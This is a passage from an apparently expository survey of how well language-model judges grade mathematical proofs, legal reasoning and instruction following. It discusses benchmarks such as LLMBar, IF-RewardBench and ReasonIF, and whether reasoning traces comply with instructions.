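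The judges in the two studies performed similarly. Gemini 3 Pro was less than two points off on 71% of student answers, slightly lower than o3's 76.5% on proofs, but some of the student problems had a longer scale, on which two points is a smaller error. The studies differ more in the human comparison, since the two people who graded student answers were always less than two points apart.

### Passing or failing a proof

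Many uses of a proof grader need only a pass or a fail. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested five judges on 200 proofs and counted a score of 6 or more as a pass. The judges were given a reference solution but no marking scheme. They agreed with the experts on 80% to 88% of the proofs, with a kappa between 0.57 and 0.72. Failing every proof would have matched the experts on 71.5%.

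The most expensive judges were not clearly the best. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of 0.72 and cost $0.32 for all 200 proofs, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.68 and cost $32.45. The difference in kappa is too small to rank them, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse on average when Grayzel repeated the test. Still, a good reference solution seems to reduce the need for a stronger judge.

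In some of the remaining disagreements, it is debatable whether the judges or the experts are right. Grayzel combined three cheap judges, passed a proof only if all three did, and had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which this panel and the experts disagreed. GPT-5.5, which saw neither side's grade, agreed with the experts on 22 and the panel on 18. Another language model is hardly neutral, but its explanations often depended on questions such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The judges' scale also caused errors because it allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7. Of the panel's 45 false passes, 32 were proofs that the experts had given a 4 or a 5.

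### Harder proofs and planted errors

The newest proof-grading study is less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts' grades had a weighted kappa of 0.76. No judge reached 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53.

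Gemini 3 Pro, with both documents, had a weighted kappa of 0.45 and gave 1.35 points too many on average. The way the proofs were made probably explains some of this. A proof with a planted error otherwise looks like the reference, so a judge that checks for the expected steps will find most of them. A model's own failed proof is more likely to depart from the reference in obvious ways. The test had only six problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that a reference can help a judge recognize a familiar argument without helping it find the flaw.

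Agreement also depends on the subject. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven judges with experts on university-level proofs and found that the judges were much too generous in combinatorics but too harsh in complex analysis.

Judges can also agree closely with people outside mathematics when there is a definite answer to compare with. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) had models explain what the parts of small neural networks do. The researchers already knew each part's function, so the judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only had to compare a short explanation with a correct one. This is closer to checking an answer than to following an argument. The lower of the two judges' scores had a kappa of 0.76 with human scores for individual parts and 0.80 for the network's overall task.

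### Legal reasoning

Legal arguments rarely have a single correct solution to compare them with. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court would find a violation. In such cases, the Court considers in four steps whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

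One prompt omitted these steps, one stated them, and one had the model derive them from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students then rated 60 assessments from 22 cases, with the Court's own reasoning available to them. Three model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed the same procedure.

The judges agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present. But the students marked about 98% of the steps as present, so a judge that always answered yes would have done equally well.

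Raters scored the thoroughness of each step from 1 to 5. On this measure, the judges agreed with one another much more than with people. The alpha among the judges was 0.41, while the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and the students' average ranged from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' consistency reflects a pattern that models share rather than human judgment.

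The students' scores make this hard to establish. Any two students usually gave scores within a point of each other, but their alpha was only 0.09, partly because most scores were 4 or 5. The judges' scores were more spread out, which makes a higher alpha easier to reach.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the scores of any two students correlate at about 0.09, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three raters gives

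3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a perfect judge would then correlate at only about √0.23 = 0.48 with the students' average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable compared with that maximum. The shared pattern is also missing from the conciseness scores, where alpha was 0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students.

The students and the judges both gave the highest average thoroughness scores to responses to the prompt that spelled out the steps, and the lowest to responses to the one that left them out. As with the proofs, they agreed more closely on averages than on single responses.

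Thoroughness had little relation to whether a forecast was correct. The correlation was 0.08, and thoroughness averaged 4.27 for correct forecasts and 4.20 for incorrect ones. But the forecasts were a weak test, because the Court found a violation in 77% of the cases. Always predicting a violation would have matched GPT-5.4's accuracy with two of the three prompts. Thoroughness also varied little and there were few cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

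### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether a developer without human labels can trust a judge because its scores stay the same over repeated runs. It used two small judges that run on a local computer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

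| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people, all questions | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Correlation with people, reasoning questions | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Average error (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama-3-8B's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's but less accurate. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people's scores. Disagreement among people can't explain the judges' poor results, because people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is very high for a 100-point scale.

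Both judges are old and weak, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the correlations are weak evidence about current judges. The reasoning figures also come from only 60 responses. But a judge of any size can be repeatable without agreeing with people. A judge that gives every response 70 points is perfectly repeatable, and so is one that always gives too much credit for a skipped step.

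Having a judge grade the same response several times removes only the errors that change from run to run. Ospanov and colleagues had their judges grade each olympiad proof 16 times and took the most common grade. With a reference solution and a marking scheme in the prompt, this improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single grade. They used a setting that makes a model's output vary little, so when a judge made a mistake, most of its 16 grades probably repeated it.

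## How well do judges tell whether an instruction was followed?

To check whether a response did what the user asked, evaluators usually split the instruction into *constraints*, separate requirements that a program or a judge can check one at a time. The ticket request contains four: the ticket costs less than €60, it arrives before noon, the response justifies the choice, and the justification has at most three numbered steps.

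The usual score is the number of constraints met divided by the number set. If *j*ₖ is 1 when the response meets constraint *k* and 0 when it does not, then for *n* constraints

score = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

The ticket response would probably score 4/4, since it does give reasons, even though one of them is false.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a response only if it meets every criterion. This lowers scores most on long lists of constraints, because missing any one of them fails the whole response. Neither rule weights constraints by importance, so a ticket that arrives too late is penalized no more than a fourth numbered step.

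### What a program can check

A few lines of code can count numbered steps. IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, relies entirely on checks like this. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can verify (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026, *LIFT*). Where code works, it is better than a judge because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write two sentences without the letter "e" and produced "A fox hops near a lone tree" as one of them, an error that a program would catch immediately.

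IFEval is now mainly of historical interest. By late 2025, He et al. considered it saturated, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on it before they trained the model further.

Code also covers only a small part of what users ask for. A program that counts numbered steps would accept three steps on the wrong topic. Code also has trouble with some constraints that look countable. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten titles of at most eight words each. The program would first have to find the titles, which a model can lay out in many ways. Another example is a request to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold. Code can detect bold text, but it can't reliably decide which adjectives express feelings. Most benchmarks since IFEval use a judge for constraints like these.

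### When is one response better than another?

Suppose three models answer the ticket request. Ticket A costs €48 and arrives at 12:20, and ticket C costs €62 and arrives at 10:50.

| Response | Under €60 | Before noon | Justified | At most three steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: ticket A, with reasons in five steps | yes | no | yes | no | 0.50 |
| Y: ticket C, in one step with no reasons | no | yes | no | yes | 0.50 |
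| Z: ticket A, with reasons in three steps | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.75 |

X and Y each meet two constraints, but not the same two. A user with a meeting at noon would prefer Y, and a user with only €60 to spend would prefer X. Nobody can say which response is better without knowing which constraints matter more, so it would be unfair to mark a judge wrong for either choice.

Z meets every constraint that X meets and also keeps to three steps, so it is better than X however the user weighs the constraints. Economists call this *Pareto dominance*. Response *v* dominates response *u* if *v* does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Z scores higher than Y but does not dominate it, because only Y gets the user there before noon.

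### Appealing answers to the wrong instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of these judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They wanted to know whether a judge would choose a response that followed the instruction over a more polished one that did not. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of responses, and only one response in each pair follows the instruction. They took 100 pairs from existing collections of human preferences, selecting or editing them so that one response was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial.

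To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues searched a dataset for a second instruction that was similar to the first but needed a different answer. For the ticket request, the second instruction might be to find a train that *leaves* before noon. They paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with an answer to the second one, usually from a stronger model. They discarded most of the candidate pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly, then checked and edited the rest by hand.

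Experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. That prompt included rules, such as giving priority to whether the response carries out the instruction, and had GPT-4 write its own criteria and answer before comparing the two responses. ChatGPT did worse than chance on many of the adversarial pairs, partly because of how Zeng and colleagues selected them.

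LLMBar no longer separates strong judges well. Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash got 88.7% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88.1%.

### Do better prompts help every judge?

The gains from Zeng and colleagues' prompts came from a handful of models. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *REIFE*, ran a much larger test with 25 open models and 15 evaluation protocols, which are procedures for prompting a judge and combining its outputs. They tried all 375 combinations on four sets of response pairs: the two parts of LLMBar, a sample from MT-Bench, and a set of summaries written to specific requirements. These are some of the results, averaged over the 25 models:

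| Protocol | Accuracy, all four sets | Accuracy, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze each response separately, then compare | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Compare with a reference answer from GPT-4o | 67.7% | 58.0% |
| Write criteria and a reference answer first | 67.6% | 58.3% |
| Choose directly (baseline) | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Explain, then choose | 65.6% | 53.6% |
| Two-round debate between assigned roles | 62.3% | 53.4% |
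| Compare several qualities in one pass | 60.8% | 40.8% |

Seven protocols beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, but none by more than 1.7 points. The best one, PRePair, led because it gained 8.3 points on the adversarial pairs, though it lost 2.2 on the summaries. Several elaborate protocols did worse than simply asking which response was better. So did the prompts from three popular leaderboards, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, even with GPT-4o as the judge.

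The gains held only partly across models. Liu and colleagues ranked the protocols separately for the ten strongest and ten weakest models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. PRePair was clearly the best protocol for weak models, while strong ones did better when they wrote criteria and a reference answer first. Weak models also tended to gain more. With the best protocol for each dataset, Mistral-7B improved by an average of 9.4 points and Llama-3.1-405B by 3.2. Choosing the best protocols after seeing the results probably inflates both figures.

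The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of protocol. Averaged over all protocols, accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemma-2B, which is no better than guessing, to 84.2% for Llama-3.1-405B. A developer with a weak judge would therefore usually gain more from replacing it than from rewriting its prompt.

### IF-RewardBench

In practice, a judge often has to rank many imperfect responses, and picking the one good response out of two is a poor test of that. Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench to test ranking directly. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of these, 393 consist of a single user request, 202 are conversations in which earlier requests still apply, and 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's.

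The benchmark contains 6,011 responses from 16 models. All responses to each instruction come from the same model, so they differ less in style and writing quality. Scripts checked the constraints for which suitable code was available. For the rest, two annotators independently judged whether each response met each constraint, agreeing with a kappa of 0.67, and a third person settled their disagreements.

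Wen and colleagues ranked one response above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. In one of their examples, the user wants a meaningful sentence of at least eight words with no more than ten different letters, and a list of those letters. One response, "She sees bees at the tree", uses few enough letters but is too short and has no list. Another is long enough and has a list, but uses thirteen letters, so neither ranks above the other. A third response meets all four constraints and ranks above both. Annotators then reviewed every ranked pair and removed the doubtful ones, such as those in which the lower-ranked response was better written. They kept 71% of the pairs, or about 9,100.

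In the main test, the judge received the list of constraints and decided whether the response met each one. Its yes-or-no answers determined each response's score, and the scores determined a ranking. Wen and colleagues used the Kendall correlation to compare this ranking with the human one.

| Judge | Kendall correlation | F1, constraints met | F1, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
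| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.609 means that Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. The human figure is a demanding standard because it comes from a new group of annotators who followed the original procedure, in which a third person settled disagreements. One person working alone might well do worse.

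### Why violations are the better test

Gemini 3 Pro's F1 of 0.909 on constraints met is high partly because 74.6% of the constraints in the benchmark were met. A judge that always answered "met" would have 100% recall and 74.6% precision, for an F1 of about 0.85, slightly higher than Llama-3.3-70B's. Its F1 on violations would be 0.

The imbalance also means that the same number of errors lowers F1 more on violations than on met constraints. Suppose 746 of 1,000 constraints are met and 254 are violated. A judge that wrongly passes 70 violations and wrongly fails 70 met constraints has an F1 of 0.91 on met constraints and 0.72 on violations. For this reason, even people score much lower on violations. The gap between a judge's two F1 scores is therefore weak evidence that it is lenient, and comparing the judge with people is more useful. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as good as people at recognizing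 met constraints but 6 points behind them on violations, and GPT-5.1 was 13 points behind on violations.

### What makes the judging harder

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They had more trouble with constraints on style or situation, such as a given role or audience, and were furthest behind people on these. A yes-or-no answer may not suit a question like whether a text is warm enough. Judges were also less accurate when an instruction chained several tasks together or made one requirement depend on a condition.

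The rankings got worse as the number of constraints grew. They also got worse when stronger models had written the responses, probably because those responses had fewer faults and differed less from one another. Judges may therefore do poorly on the newest models, whose responses should be the hardest to tell apart.

When Wen and colleagues also had judges compare responses without a list of constraints, Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.238 to 0.054. They tested dedicated reward models, which are trained to score or compare whole responses, only without the list. The best of these reached 0.133, far below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 is not a fair comparison because it had the list.

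Part of the difficulty without a list came from conflicts between the system prompt and the user. In one group of instructions with many such conflicts, most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, although the system prompt should have taken priority. GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568 on this group, much worse than guessing. These judges may have been good at spotting which response followed which request but wrong about which request had priority.

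A judge with a low correlation on the benchmark can still choose fairly good responses. Wen and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Using lists of constraints, Gemini 3 Flash chose responses that met 85.1% of the constraints on average. Qwen-2.5-7B's choices met 80.7%, although its correlation on the benchmark was only 0.094. When one model writes all eight responses, even a bad choice may be nearly as good as the best one.

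### Newer judges and partly met constraints

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. People had labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and agreement between any two annotators on a shared sample was at least 0.81 (kappa). Since 555 of the labels were "yes", a judge that always output "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time.

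| Judge, with reasoning turned on | Accuracy | Average F1 over the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.616 |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 |

The average F1 shows that all three judges detect failures. But Sonnet and GPT-5.2 were less accurate than a judge that always answers "yes", so the satisfied constraints they marked down must outnumber the failures they labelled correctly, and they can't simply be too lenient. The judges were worst at recognizing "partial", which they more often labelled "yes".

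*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) had a similar result for AI agents' behavior, which three psychologists scored against fixed rubrics with 0, 1 or 2 points per item. The judge's score matched theirs on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and in the most common disagreement the judge gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1. Splitting up a constraint that has several parts may therefore help, since the judge would no longer have to score partial success.

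Agreement between model judges and people on single rubric items varies between studies. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 between the small open model gpt-oss-20b and two members of the research team, on 664 items. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. The studies used different judges and different tasks, so these results don't show which judge is better.

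Judges score lowest on items chosen because judges disagree about them. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had four models check responses against lists of criteria and kept the criteria on which the models disagreed. The four models then judged each of these criteria separately. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also judged the item. Items on which those two agreed went into a hard set of 1,452, with their shared answer as the label.

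On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, GPT-5.1 had 72.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. People who checked 160 items from the whole benchmark agreed with only 85.0% of the labels. Small differences between the top scores therefore mean little, and some of the judges' apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the large gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

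### What the judge should read

Goldstein and colleagues found a large improvement from showing the judge less text. Their benchmark has models write long documents in which each constraint applies to one section, such as a requirement to cover the history of a championship. People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a passage, of which 78 were violations. The open model Gemma-4-31B then judged the same constraints in two ways:

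| Text given to the judge | Violations caught | Met constraints wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full request and whole document | 10 of 78 | 3 of 227 |
| Short request and relevant passage | 33 of 78 | 6 of 227 |

When given the whole document, Gemma approved almost everything. Goldstein and colleagues think it failed to find the relevant passage rather than misjudging it. This is plausible, but they shortened the request at the same time as they switched to the passage, so the shorter request may explain some of the improvement. The change of input mattered more than the choice of judge. Even the weakest of four judges had a higher average F1 score across the two labels with the passage than Gemma had with the whole document.

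Gemma missed 45 of the 78 violations, and Goldstein and colleagues use it to score the content requirements in their benchmark. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the documents with separate sections. Code determines part of that score, but the part that depends on Gemma is probably too high.

Judging one criterion at a time also seems to help. Pan and colleagues found it more accurate than judging the whole list in one call. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Huynh and colleagues found the same for essay scoring and instruction following, and found that adding examples and context to the rubric also helped. More complex rubrics made agreement with people worse. Separate calls cost more, since a response with eight constraints needs eight of them. Wen and colleagues used a single call per response for this reason, so some of the judges in IF-RewardBench might have done better with separate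 calls.

Repeating the judgment helps less reliably. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised GLM-4.6's correlation on IF-RewardBench from 0.422 to 0.484, but raised Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296.

Another option is to train the judge on human verdicts. He et al. had experts write the criteria for each prompt, decide whether responses met them, and explain why. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 against the experts rose from 0.515 with prompting alone to 0.728 after training on these decisions, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

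Training of this kind needs thousands of expert labels. A cheaper approach is to clarify the rubric's wording without human labels, in the hope that judges will then apply it correctly. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this and found that the judges agreed more with one another afterwards, but no more with people than before.

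## Does sound reasoning go with following the instruction?

The ticket response meets all four constraints in the request, although step 2 gives a false price. A response can therefore follow the instruction without sound reasoning behind it. An instruction can also apply to the trace itself, for example if the user asks the model to think in Spanish. That leaves three things to score:

- whether the response obeys the instruction
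- whether the trace obeys any instruction about the trace
- whether the trace is sound, meaning that its steps are grounded and valid

A trace written in Spanish, as instructed, is still unsound if it misreads €48 as €68. Another trace might contain no errors but fail to follow the instruction because it is in English. Both could end in a response that recommends ticket B in three numbered steps.

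### Does thinking first make the response more obedient?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that it usually does the opposite. They tested 15 models on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with constraints that can depend on one another. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step. Only the final answer counted toward the score, which is the percentage of constraints met. These are some of the results:

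| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, after reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

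Every model scored lower on ComplexBench, and all but Mixtral scored lower on IFEval, where the average loss was between 5 and 6 points. Scores also fell slightly with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.9 points lower than V3 on IFEval and 0.1 lower on ComplexBench, though differences in training may explain some of that gap.

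Li and colleagues read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when it covered the content but not a simple limit on length, or when the model added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

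Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They used GPT-4o to pick out the words in each instruction that stated a constraint, then measured how much attention went to those words while the model wrote its answer. This measure, *constraint attention*, was lower when the model reasoned before answering. But the weights for each new token add up to 1, so a long reasoning trace tends to draw attention away from the instruction even if the model retains every constraint. The trace may also repeat the constraint, in which case the model could attend to the repetition instead. Li and colleagues offer the drop as only a partial explanation.

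They also tried four remedies. The last column is the average change on IFEval for 13 of the models, compared with reasoning every time.

| Remedy | Method | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The prompt includes typical failures and their corrections | −8.9 |
| Self-reflection | The model reviews its reasoning and answer, then revises them | +4.2 |
| Self-selected reasoning | The model decides whether to reason | −0.7 |
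| Classifier-selected reasoning | A separate trained classifier decides | +4.9 |

The examples sharply lowered some models' scores, with Llama-3.1-70B falling from 77.3% to 44.5%. The average for self-selected reasoning is negative only because Mixtral lost 23 points. The classifier recovered most of the points lost to reasoning, but on IFEval a developer could avoid the whole loss by not asking for reasoning. Self-reflection sometimes raised a model above its direct score, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (92.1%, compared with 90.6%). On ComplexBench, however, self-reflection lowered most models' scores, while the classifier raised Llama-3.1-70B from 60.2% to 67.8%, slightly above its direct score.

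### Do newer models still show the effect?

The step-by-step prompt changed the wording of the request as well as whether the model reasoned. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this by switching thinking mode on and off in the same models. It counted an IFEval prompt as passed only if the response met all its constraints. With thinking on, five Qwen3 models scored between 0.6 and 3.5 points lower. Three of four Hunyuan models scored between 1.5 and 3.3 points higher, and the fourth did not change.

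These averages hide larger changes in both directions. Between 10% and 20% of the prompts had a different result for Qwen3 with thinking on. For the 14-billion-parameter model, thinking fixed 4.8% of the prompts and broke 5.4%. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into three groups:

| Constraints | Qwen3, all responses | Qwen3, responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: counting or coordinating across the whole response | +5.3 | +3.6 |
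| Precision: exact local form, where one stray comma can fail | −8.5 | −1.8 |
| Others | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Much of the loss on precision seems to come from changes in length, since it shrinks when the two responses differ by no more than 20% in word count. The groups were based on the Qwen3 results, so the contrast in the table is partly a result of how they were chosen. The Hunyuan models are a better test, because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at their results. With thinking on, all four models did 11 to 20 points better on planning and 5 to 10 points worse on precision.

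Discussion of a constraint in the trace is also a poor predictor of whether the response will follow it. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to score how closely the most relevant passage of each Qwen3 trace matched the constraint. The correlation between this score and success was 0.02 for planning, −0.05 for precision and 0.15 for the rest. A different measure of relevance gave 0.21 for precision, so the exact figures depend on the measure, but none is large. A judge that finds "I must avoid commas" in a trace still has to check the response for commas.

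The Qwen3 and Hunyuan models date from 2025. *SyntaxBench* (2026) includes newer models, though its tasks involve manipulating characters rather than following a user's constraints. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. There seems to be no published test of whether the strongest models of late 2026 still lose precision by thinking.

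Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Li and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added constraints that a program could check. Models that reasoned better often followed the constraints less reliably. But the models also differed in their training, so better reasoning may not be the cause.

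### Instructions about the trace

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, moved the constraints from the response to the trace. They took 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, and added one of six instructions to each. The model had to do one of the following in its reasoning:

- use only a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact disclaimer, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI"
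- wrap the text in JSON
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

Language-identification software checked the first, and simple text-matching rules checked the others. The word limit was strict. Without any instruction, GPT-OSS-120B stayed under it only a fifth of the time, and the other models usually wrote longer traces.

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues also asked the models to write their reasoning in the response and follow the same instruction there. On average, six open models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of responses. Qwen3-235B did best in the response, at 78.7%, but followed the instruction in only 25.0% of its traces. No trace from any model met the requirements for JSON or capital letters.

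Language was the easiest instruction: every model scored at least 27%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%. But 14 of the 52 language instructions specified English, so a model that ignored them all and reasoned in English would also have scored 27%.

Explaining which text counts as reasoning made no clear difference in a test on three models, so confusion about this doesn't seem to cause the failures. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, though no model reached 45%. Some of that gain came from second traces being shorter and so meeting the word limit. Compliance varies widely among newer open models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports about 50% compliance in the traces of GLM-5.2, but less than 10% for Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

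### Could difficulty explain the link with accuracy?

Kwon and colleagues report that trace compliance rises with accuracy in all six models, with an average correlation of 0.78. They grouped the questions by source dataset and, for each model, correlated compliance with accuracy across the five datasets. Accuracy is high on grade-school problems and low on competition problems, so the correlation mainly reflects how hard each dataset is. It does not support the conclusion that a compliant trace is more likely to be a good one. Kwon and colleagues likewise conclude that models comply less as problems get harder.

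Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and obedience makes no difference to its accuracy within either set:

| Questions | Traces that obey | Accuracy if the trace obeys | Accuracy if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 100 | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 10 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 40 of 200 | 84% | 70% |

The 14-point advantage in the last row comes entirely from the larger share of easy questions among the traces that followed the instruction. To find out whether following the instruction is a sign of better reasoning, researchers would have to compare traces that followed it with traces that didn't on the same question.

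Each correlation also rests on only five groups, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the six models reach that. Length accounts for some of the link, since hard problems lead to long traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. When Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for three of the other models. Difficulty itself probably has an effect, since *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* also reports that models follow instructions less in their traces on harder problems.

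In another of their experiments, a model became better at following instructions but not at reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on traces that a program or another model had edited to follow the instructions. In the longer of two training runs, compliance rose from 11% to 44% while accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, so the increased compliance may not have caused it.

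None of these checks tests whether a trace is sound, so nonsense written in capital letters would pass the capitalization check, and a correct proof containing a comma would fail the check that forbids commas.

### Right decisions with incomplete justifications

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores both a model's decision and the reasons for it. Its tasks require a model to apply written rules to cases in public policy, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. In one illustration, two reasoning traces end with the correct decision, which is to reject a claim. The reason given in the first is a missed deadline, although a valid waiver excuses the delay. The second takes the waiver into account, and the reason given is that the policy does not cover the loss.

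Six open models produced 86,784 traces, each with a separate one-line decision. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the claims that each trace made, without seeing the correct answer or filling in gaps. A program, the reference verifier, then compared the list with a reference justification. It checked whether the trace:

1. used the required rules
2. judged every required condition correctly
3. supported those judgments with evidence
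4. combined them as the rules prescribe
5. led to the correct decision

A justification is complete only if it passes all five checks.

| Model | Correct decisions | Complete justifications | Correct decisions with an incomplete justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
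| gpt-oss-120b | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |

The last column is a share of the correct decisions, and it averages 40.2%. Models that make better decisions also justify them more completely. But even for the best model, about one in four correct decisions has an incomplete justification.

The verifier can mark a sound argument as incomplete. In one contract case, the rule required a negative decision if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly, pointed to the contradicted one and answered "negative". This argument is valid, but the verifier marked it incomplete because the final step did not mention the other two conditions. Dropping the check on how judgments combine lowers the average from 40.2% to 35.7%, but the remaining checks can still penalize a short but sufficient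 argument.

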